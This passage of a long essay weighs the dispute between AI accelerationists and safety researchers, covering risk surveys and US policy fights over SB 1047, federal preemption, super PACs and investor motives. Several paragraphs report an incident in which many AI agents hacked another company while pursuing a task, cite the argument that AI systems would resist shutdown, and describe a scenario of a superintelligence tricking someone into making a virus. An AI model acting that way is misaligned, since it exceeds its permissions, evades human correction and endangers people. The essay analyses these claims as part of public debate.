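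AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on a Hungarian business site, the median had risen to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3 per cent. Under the most hopeful assumption in the table above, that AI would prevent all deaths, moving from 5 to 10 per cent is enough to turn someone from an opponent of a five-year delay into a supporter. (The comparison is rough, because people could lose power permanently without dying.)

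These figures don't represent all AI researchers. Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and people at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because they publish less than they used to. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey. He objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions assume the doomers' point of view.

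AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that respondents got different versions of the question at random, and every version had a median of 5 or 10 per cent. That is a good reply to a complaint about wording, but not to a worry about who responds. If other sceptics refused, as Dietterich did, the average will be too high. Selection can have a large effect. When the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a very similar question before the event, their median was between 40 and 60 per cent.

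Wording can still matter a great deal for other questions. In the 2024 survey, the researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Since their forecasts differed by 56 years on two such similar questions, the researchers may not have very firm opinions about extinction either.

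A different panel gave lower figures. In May and June 2026, for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to contribute to a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. If we could move from rapid to slow progress, the eight-point drop in risk would save an expected 64 million lives or so if the catastrophe killed exactly a tenth of humanity (roughly as many as die in a normal year), and 640 million if it killed everybody. Forecasters who agree on the probability can therefore disagree about delay if they imagine catastrophes of different sizes.

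Individual estimates of the risk cover nearly the whole range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, at under 0.01 per cent and Yudkowsky at over 95 per cent. Buterin, at 10 per cent, is much closer to LeCun's figure but would side with Yudkowsky. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hinton called 10 per cent "not an unreasonable estimate" the same week, but International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

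### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement may come from what people have read. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many machine learning experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety. They might worry more if they knew the arguments. But people who already find an idea convincing are more likely to read about it, which is why people who have read a lot about UFOs aren't a good guide to whether aliens have visited us.

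A more basic disagreement is whether very capable systems will pursue goals of their own. Engineers train a modern AI system by rewarding behaviour they like rather than by programming its goals, so it may learn to pursue something that was only correlated with the reward. Yudkowsky and Soares think we can't inspect such a system well enough to tell whether this has happened, and that the goals it learned in training may not last once it can rewrite itself. They also expect it to resist being switched off, whatever its goal, because it couldn't achieve that goal once it was off. Andreessen thinks AI has no more goals than a toaster, and if he is right, none of these problems will arise.

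People who fear AI now point to an incident from the summer of 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents hacked into another company while trying to solve a problem. The Los Angeles Times describes this as partly what doomers have long worried about. Safety researchers had predicted that systems would use harmful means to reach a goal that people gave them, and the agents did so. The incident fits that prediction even if, as an accelerationist can reply, the agents had no goals of their own because people gave them the problem.

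The incident is much weaker evidence about whether AI could kill everyone. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project imagines a superintelligent system tricking someone into making a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubts it would be that easy. He compares making a virus to building a Lego model without instructions, where one wrong piece makes everything collapse, and says that if it were easy, drug design would be very easy too. Xing's objection is strongest against systems about as intelligent as humans, but Larsen is describing a much more intelligent one, and nobody knows how much easier the extra intelligence would make the task.

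A system with no goals of its own might still be dangerous if, as Nielsen fears, it obeyed a doomsday cult.

Accelerationists expect many good AI systems to restrain a bad one. Competition has worked reasonably well against computer viruses, because companies that sell security software have a strong reason to find new viruses. But rivals only protect a third party if one of them has a reason to, and competing fishing fleets, for example, don't protect the fish. Companies that train their systems in similar ways may also give them the same faults, in which case having many systems would not help. And some attacks succeed before anybody can respond, so a good system may identify a deadly biological virus but be unable to stop it.

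The camps also disagree about whether an argument can count as evidence when nothing like the predicted event has ever happened. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims need to be falsifiable and that unfalsifiable ones resemble religious arguments. She isn't an accelerationist, but Andreessen makes the same complaint.

Nielsen thinks the demand for a detailed scenario is reasonable but unusually hard to meet, for three reasons. If people can already describe a route to extinction in detail, finding it didn't take superhuman intelligence. A sufficiently convincing warning would probably lead people to prevent the disaster. Anyone who worked out a practical method would be wise not to publish it. These points are plausible, but they would also apply if there were no danger, so they excuse the lack of a detailed scenario but are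 not evidence of danger.

Nielsen's example from the history of nuclear weapons supports both camps. Admiral William Leahy, a senior adviser to the American president, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. His experience with chemical explosives misled him about a new kind of weapon. But when Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned Franklin Roosevelt, they could say which materials would sustain a chain reaction and why. Safety researchers have no explanation that precise and must rely on weaker comparisons, such as what happened to other animals when a more intelligent species arrived. Accelerationists prefer to compare AI with earlier technologies, most of which made people's lives better.

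How much proof to ask for depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Bengio and colleagues point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough. Part of the disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof, which no experiment can settle. An accelerationist may place it on anyone who wants to stop people from building things, while a safety researcher may place it on anyone who wants to risk other people's lives.

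### Markets, pauses and treaties

Even people who agree that the danger is real can disagree about whether governments would make it better or worse.

Markets deter most careless businesses because a company that sells a dangerous product can lose customers, pay more for insurance and face lawsuits. These penalties come after the harm, so they don't work for extinction, which would leave no one to sue. An accelerationist can answer that smaller accidents will probably come first and that companies will learn from them. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that, by 2050, AI will drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Some of the forecasters expected such events to bring protective rules before anything much worse happened, but that protection would come partly from governments.

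Licensing would require a company to get permission before training or releasing its most powerful systems, so a regulator could refuse before anyone was hurt. Accelerationists reply that regulators refuse too often, because the public blames them for accidents they allowed but never hears about the cures they delayed. Companies have the opposite bias, because they would keep the profits from a risky system while everyone shared the danger.

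Publishing a powerful system for anyone to use is harder to undo than a licence or a pause, because nobody can recall the system once thousands of people have copied it. Open release does prevent a few companies or governments from controlling AI, and accelerationists think such control is the greater danger. Whether open release is a good policy therefore depends on whether the main threat is a tyrant or something that any of those thousands of people could do.

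Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could fail. Developers might move to less careful countries or continue in secret. An exemption for national security might push the work into the military. Computers and algorithms might keep improving while companies were forbidden to train larger systems, so that progress would be explosive once the pause ended. He thinks there would be fewer of these risks if a leading company used its head start to test a system than if a government imposed a moratorium, because the company's pause would end automatically when a competitor caught up. But he admits that the leading companies are now only months apart, which leaves little time for such testing.

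*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the competition between companies. If each company would lose by stopping alone, halting the race requires all the relevant companies and governments to coordinate. Bostrom accepts that a global agreement would avoid some of the problems of a pause in one country. But he fears that the agreement might become permanent, because no country would be left where AI could develop, and that its enforcement system might eventually become totalitarian.

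Libertarians in both camps can share that fear, but it isn't clearly a reason to speed up AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave roughly a 25 per cent chance that rapid AI progress would be followed by at least two more of the world's ten largest economies becoming authoritarian by 2040. Those who expected more authoritarian countries argued that AI would improve surveillance and censorship tools. Someone who distrusts the state therefore has to compare the power a government would need to slow AI with the power AI might give that government.

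More than half of the researchers who answered a survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026).

### Whether that makes the disagreement small

Torres can argue that none of this affects the ideal. In Bostrom's comparison with surgery, the two camps are like doctors who disagree about whether to operate. Each wants the patient to live, and each would change their mind if a scan showed that the other was right. Their disagreement doesn't mean they have different philosophies of medicine. Shear and Bensinger, who favour accelerating nearly everything except AI, fit this description well. If AGI were proved safe, they would have little left to argue about with Andreessen.

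Critics can reply that many of the largest political disputes are about facts. In 2003, most supporters and opponents of the invasion of Iraq agreed that Saddam Hussein was a tyrant. They disagreed about whether he had weapons of mass destruction and what a war would do, and few would call that a small disagreement. The dispute over whether building AGI will kill everyone is also among the largest.

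The comparison with doctors also leaves out that a patient can refuse an operation. Suppose two people agree that AGI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone and would otherwise bring enormous benefits. One thinks a company may build it because it will probably save more lives than it ends. The other thinks no company may take that risk with billions of people who never agreed to it. They agree on the facts and may hope for the same future, but they disagree about what people may do to others without their consent.

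I think Torres is right that the disagreement is small if we measure it by how many beliefs a person like Shear would have to change to join the other camp. It is very large if we look at what people would do. The first measure is enough to show that the camps have similar ideals, but the same essay also calls them "equally dangerous in their own ways", which depends on what they would do. Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. On that question, Torres is much closer to Yudkowsky than Yudkowsky is to Andreessen. Torres can still reject the future Yudkowsky hopes for, but anyone who wants the race to AGI stopped has a reason to think that the people trying to stop it are less dangerous than the people trying to speed it up.

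## What the camps do in politics and what investors stand to gain

Since 2024 accelerationists and safety researchers have repeatedly faced the same political decisions, and they have nearly always taken opposite sides. We can therefore compare what they did as well as what they wrote.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill that in its final form covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, keep the means to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. California could also have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported it.

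Andreessen's firm, a16z, campaigned against Wiener's bill. One of its main arguments was that the threat of lawsuits might stop developers from publishing models that anyone can download, because developers can't control what strangers do with their copies. Many start-ups depend on these models. This was a fair objection to the first draft, and Wiener changed the bill so that developers didn't need to be able to shut down copies they no longer controlled. Other parts of the campaign were less fair. Wiener accused a16z and Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, of spreading a false claim that developers could go to prison for failing to predict harm.

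OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill too. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk supported the bill although it would have covered his own AI company, xAI. The legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it selected models by size and cost rather than by how dangerous their uses were. A year later he signed a milder law, also by Wiener, that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but not to hire auditors.

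Andreessen's theory that the heads of AI companies are bootleggers fits this case poorly. If the bill would have protected the largest companies from competition, they should have supported it, but three of them opposed it.

### The attempts to override state laws

The next fight was in Washington, over whether federal law should override, or "preempt", state rules on AI. Supporters of a single national rule argue that a small company can't keep up with fifty different ones. Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade group, made this argument at a December 2026 debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He said inconsistent rules cost smaller businesses the most and might lead some services to leave a state.

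In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Andreessen's firm supported the idea. Safety groups campaigned against it, and Amodei attacked it in the New York Times. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. That margin exaggerates how unpopular the moratorium was, since Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once he knew he had lost.

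Trump then tried to get much the same result without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and that made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, Johnston (2026) credits a16z with successfully pushing for the order. Johnston is hostile to the firm, but it had been publicly asking for a national rule.

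A president can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has consistently said so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But the White House could still pressure state politicians. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and allowing whistleblowers to sue. A House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died there. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that Fiefia later beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary by more than two to one.

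Colorado also backed down from a broad AI law it had passed in 2024. xAI and the Justice Department both sued to stop the law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill in Congress that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in return, required the leading companies to be audited every six months. Few people outside the industry liked the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names labour unions and consumer advocates among the other critics, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter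 against the freeze.

The two sponsors introduced a narrower bill in July, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from adding duties on only three subjects: openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, after her party won the midterm elections, Trahan proposed narrowing it further so that any state law stricter than the federal one would survive. Obernolte hadn't agreed to her changes by the start of December. After eighteen months, supporters of an override had obtained an executive order and frightened some state legislators, but they hadn't secured a statute.

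### The money in the 2026 elections

In August 2025 a16z helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs are American political funds that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Safety advocates responded with a network called Public First. In the table, the figures for money raised come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, which used federal election records. The spending figures and the results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

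| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | One light set of national rules | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Best-known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Money raised | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

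Leading the Future's better record of backing winners means little, because it gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats. Its most famous success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law on AI safety, in a June 2026 congressional primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

The group planned to talk about whatever moved voters, such as immigration, without necessarily mentioning AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Voters who saw its advertisements may therefore not have known that AI was the issue. The cryptocurrency industry had done the same in 2024. The tactic makes more sense as a way to frighten legislators than as a way to promote a philosophy, because legislators only need to know why the group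 is spending the money.

The victory over Bores also lost the fund further donations. Brockman had given $25 million and planned to give the same again, but he backed out after many OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the fund's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he wouldn't give any more. In the autumn the network and its allies spent heavily on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, but she lost a seat that her party had expected to keep. NDTV Profit puts that spending at more than $4.1 million, while *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) gives $4.8 million for two linked committees. Wiener, whose California bill a16z had helped to defeat, won a seat in Congress with Public First's support.

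Democrats took both houses. In exit polls, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their choice, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Many voters were angry about data centres near their homes, and 43 cities voted to restrict them. People who oppose a nearby data centre may have no opinion about superintelligence, so safety groups would be wrong to take all of this as support for their own concerns.

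Money did not reliably buy agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then came out in favour of state rules that the fund's donors oppose. But the fund can succeed without persuading most politicians because, as its spokesman pointed out after the election, a law on AI needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 reluctant senators can stop one.

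### How investors answered the calls to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they asked the government for tools to slow AI down if that became necessary. Amodei took up the letter's phrase in September, in the essay that called for a slowdown. Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said they supported a slower or more deliberate pace, though Altman added that pacing did "not mean 'stopping'".

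Investors who had opposed regulation were mostly suspicious. Sacks, who had left the White House in March, said that if the companies' unreleased models were really so dangerous, they should stop building them and not ask for special treatment. "You guys are the frontier," he wrote in a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* This is a good argument against a company that wants a favour in return for caution, but a weaker one against the call for coordination, because a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival. Amodei had asked for exemptions from competition law so that companies could slow down together, as The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* notes. Four customers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that they had already made an illegal deal to slow down.

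Lonsdale, the investor who had praised Verdon's movement, called what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing "very dangerous" because it could leave a few companies in control of policy. According to Inc. Russia, Matt Murphy of Menlo Ventures, an early backer of Anthropic, called talk of a slowdown a distraction, saying that a shortage of computing power was holding the market back. He thought that even if models improved 20 or 30 per cent more slowly, the economics of the business would hardly change.

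Trump opposed the slowdown more loudly than any investor. He wrote that fears of AI going rogue were overblown and that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). The worry about China is reasonable, but his administration had agreed the previous December to let Nvidia sell some of its advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The administration would be unlikely to approve these sales if it thought competition with China left no room for caution.

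Trump's view of the danger has also changed over time. Horowitz recalls him saying over dinner in 2024 that AI was "very scary" but that America had to win. In October 2026, a few weeks after dismissing such fears, he appointed Jay Clayton to lead a new task force on AI. In *AI #189*, Zvi called Clayton an excellent choice and a great relief, given who else might have got the job. The administration's hostility to state AI laws has been much steadier than its view of the risk.

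### What commercial interest predicts

A simple explanation is that investors oppose regulation because they own AI companies. On this view, Andreessen's manifesto is what an owner of AI companies would say anyway, and we needn't ask whether it shares an ideology with Bostrom's books.

An AI investor's beliefs and financial interests usually favor the same actions, so we can't tell from most of a16z's record which one explains it. Someone who thinks AI will save the world will buy shares in it, but anyone who owns the shares also has a financial reason to think so. To separate the two explanations, we need cases where they predict different behavior. If interest is what matters, we would expect investors to welcome rules that make their holdings more valuable, and people with similar holdings to act alike whatever they believe. If ideology matters more, we would expect investors to oppose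 such rules even when it costs them money.

Cryptocurrency is one test of whether a16z's politics follow its financial interest or a general dislike of regulation. By the summer of 2026, a16z and its founders had given at least $115.5 million to federal politics in that election cycle. Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor* reports that $47.5 million of it went to Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry. As Latin Times' *Who Is Andreessen Horowitz, the Silicon Valley Powerhouse Outspending Musk and Soros* explains, Fairshake argues that cryptocurrency companies need a clearer legal framework to grow, and a16z is one of the largest investors in them. The request fits its financial interest better. But an admirer of Hayek can defend it, because Hayek wanted governments to make clear rules in advance so that people could plan around them, and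 without a new law cryptocurrency companies often faced lawsuits under old ones.

The campaign to override state laws is harder to defend on principle. Verdon and bayeslord argue that civilisation should keep variety high, and Andreessen distrusts anyone who plans from the centre. Letting each state try its own policy sounds like what all three recommend. Yet Fiefia, who wants to regulate AI, calls the states "laboratories of democracy", while a16z asks Washington for a single rule. The accelerationists can reply that a developer won't train a separate model for Utah, so one strict state can end up deciding for everybody. That would justify overriding state laws on how companies train models, but not a Utah law on what chatbots say to children there.

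A small case from outside AI separates the two explanations more clearly. In a 2020 essay called "It's Time to Build", Andreessen complained that American cities had stopped building enough homes. Two years later the town of Atherton, where he owned property, considered allowing blocks of flats. He and his wife wrote to object, partly because the flats would lower the value of their home. One letter proves little about his politics, but it shows that he can hold a principle sincerely enough to publish it and still drop it when it would cost him money.

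Self-interest also explains why people who have shown no sympathy for accelerationism joined the opposition to a slowdown. NPR quotes Nick Frosst of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, as saying that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few companies with the most computing power and money. David Bellamy works on a model that he thinks is about six months behind the leaders, and he fears that a freeze would keep it there.

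Lonsdale is the best evidence on the other side. He owns part of Anthropic and says he is proud of it, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026), yet he attacks the regulation that Anthropic wants. If he is right that the rules would entrench the leading companies, he is arguing against his own investment, which looks like conviction. But the evidence is weaker because his firm also invests in many technology companies that might lose from the same rules. The same difficulty applies to a16z, which has invested in both OpenAI and much smaller companies. Nobody outside these firms can add up the gains and losses, so almost any position they take can be explained as protecting their investments.

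Mike Masnick offers a third explanation in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026). He thinks Andreessen and Horowitz wanted access to power more than any policy. When they explained in July 2024 why they were supporting Trump, they complained at length that Joe Biden wouldn't meet them, and happily described a three-hour dinner with Trump. Masnick is very hostile to both men, and people who want a policy also want meetings with whoever decides it. But his explanation, unlike the others, accounts for why they talked so much about the dinner.

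In the June 2023 essay for Truthdig, Torres grants that Microsoft and Google are "of course driven by the profit motive", but calls this "only part of the picture" and says that the TESCREAL bundle is no less integral. Torres is explaining why companies are trying to build AGI at all, not why investors dislike regulation. Murphy's remark unexpectedly lends this explanation some support. If today's models are already good enough for the market to keep growing, profit alone doesn't obviously require anyone to build a much more intelligent one. In September 2026, the journalist Albergotti (2026) made a similar point in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggesting that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch.

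Competition for profit could still explain why the race continues. Bellamy expects that in a freeze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. If customers always go to the best model, each company has to keep improving its own, even if all of them would make more money by stopping together. Profit is worse at explaining why people started the race in the years when AGI earned nothing, and Torres's account is most convincing on that question.

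### The same test for safety groups

Safety organisations have rich backers too, and some have invested in AI companies. Tallinn put money into DeepMind early on, and he and Moskovitz were among Anthropic's first investors in 2021. A rule that burdened Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic could make their Anthropic shares more valuable. Anthropic also provided half of Public First's money.

The test again requires cases in which an investor's beliefs and financial interests conflict. The clearest is the demand for a complete halt. Tallinn has long supported MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, which wants governments to stop every company, including Anthropic, from building superintelligence. Such a halt would probably destroy much of the value of his shares. An investor who gave money only to protect his holdings would not have chosen MIRI. Moskovitz has pledged to give away most of his fortune,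 so he would gain less than an ordinary investor from a rise in the share price.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, faced the accusation more directly. While his organisation was promoting SB 1047, opponents pointed out that he had helped found a company that tests AI systems for safety, and that the bill's audits might bring it customers. He gave up his shares, which removed that reason to doubt him, and invited the venture capitalists to give up theirs. They could hardly have accepted, since their job is to invest in technology companies.

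Anthropic does less well on this test. In October 2026 someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Zvi, in *AI #191*, described it as similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker, and found the company's first explanations worse than none. He is on the safety side, which makes the criticism more credible. But the leak doesn't fit the accusation of regulatory capture either. A company that wanted to crush small rivals would ask for rules so demanding that only rich companies could comply. Asking for weak rules suggests instead that Anthropic wants some regulation and would like it to be easy to comply with.

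Money is an even weaker explanation for the employees who wanted a slowdown, since many people at these companies own shares in them. OpenAI's staff objected when Brockman paid for a campaign against regulation, even though the campaign was meant to help their own company. If one answers that a slowdown would protect the leading companies and so make the employees' shares safer, then financial interest would predict both the donation and the objection to it.

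NDTV Profit reports that the two political networks are "both unabashed promoters of AI" and get most of their money from the technology industry. This description is consistent with Gebru's view of the two camps. It fits Anthropic, which sells AI, but not MIRI, and Public First's funding is better evidence about the part of the safety movement that works inside companies than about the part that wants those companies to stop.

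### Alliances across the camps

The camps often want the same laws on subjects other than AI. Open Philanthropy, which funds much safety research, has also given money since 2015 to groups that campaign for more housing. In March 2025 it announced a $120 million fund to speed up economic growth and science, partly by making it easier to build homes and infrastructure. Andreessen would probably find little to dislike in that plan. Before Wiener wrote SB 1047, he was best known for bills that make it easier to build flats in California, and many people in the technology industry who fought him over AI agree with him about housing. This is what one would expect if most safety researchers, like Shear and Bensinger, fear AGI and not technology in general.

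On AI itself, safety groups have found their allies elsewhere. A group that campaigns for economic security co-sponsored SB 1047, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members worry about digital copies of themselves, urged Newsom to sign it. EPIC, which usually works on privacy and civil rights, has fought the override of state laws as hard as any safety group. Its reasons are close to those of AI ethics, and most safety groups took the same side.

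Sometimes one politician combines these concerns. Greg Casar, who leads the progressives in the House, said after the election that Democrats must protect "Americans' jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires". The word "lives" reflects a fear of extinction, which Zvi reports Casar got from reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A labour politician who learned about AI from Yudkowsky is hard to place on Torres's map, which puts AI ethics three feet away from both camps.

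Groups with different beliefs can form alliances like these for a particular purpose, but the alliances have limits. In North Carolina's Democratic primary in March 2026, a committee linked to Public First spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, a sitting member of Congress who works on AI policy, against Nida Allam, a challenger from the left. Foushee won narrowly. Progressives who had opposed the override alongside safety groups were then reminded that half of the network's money came from an AI company.
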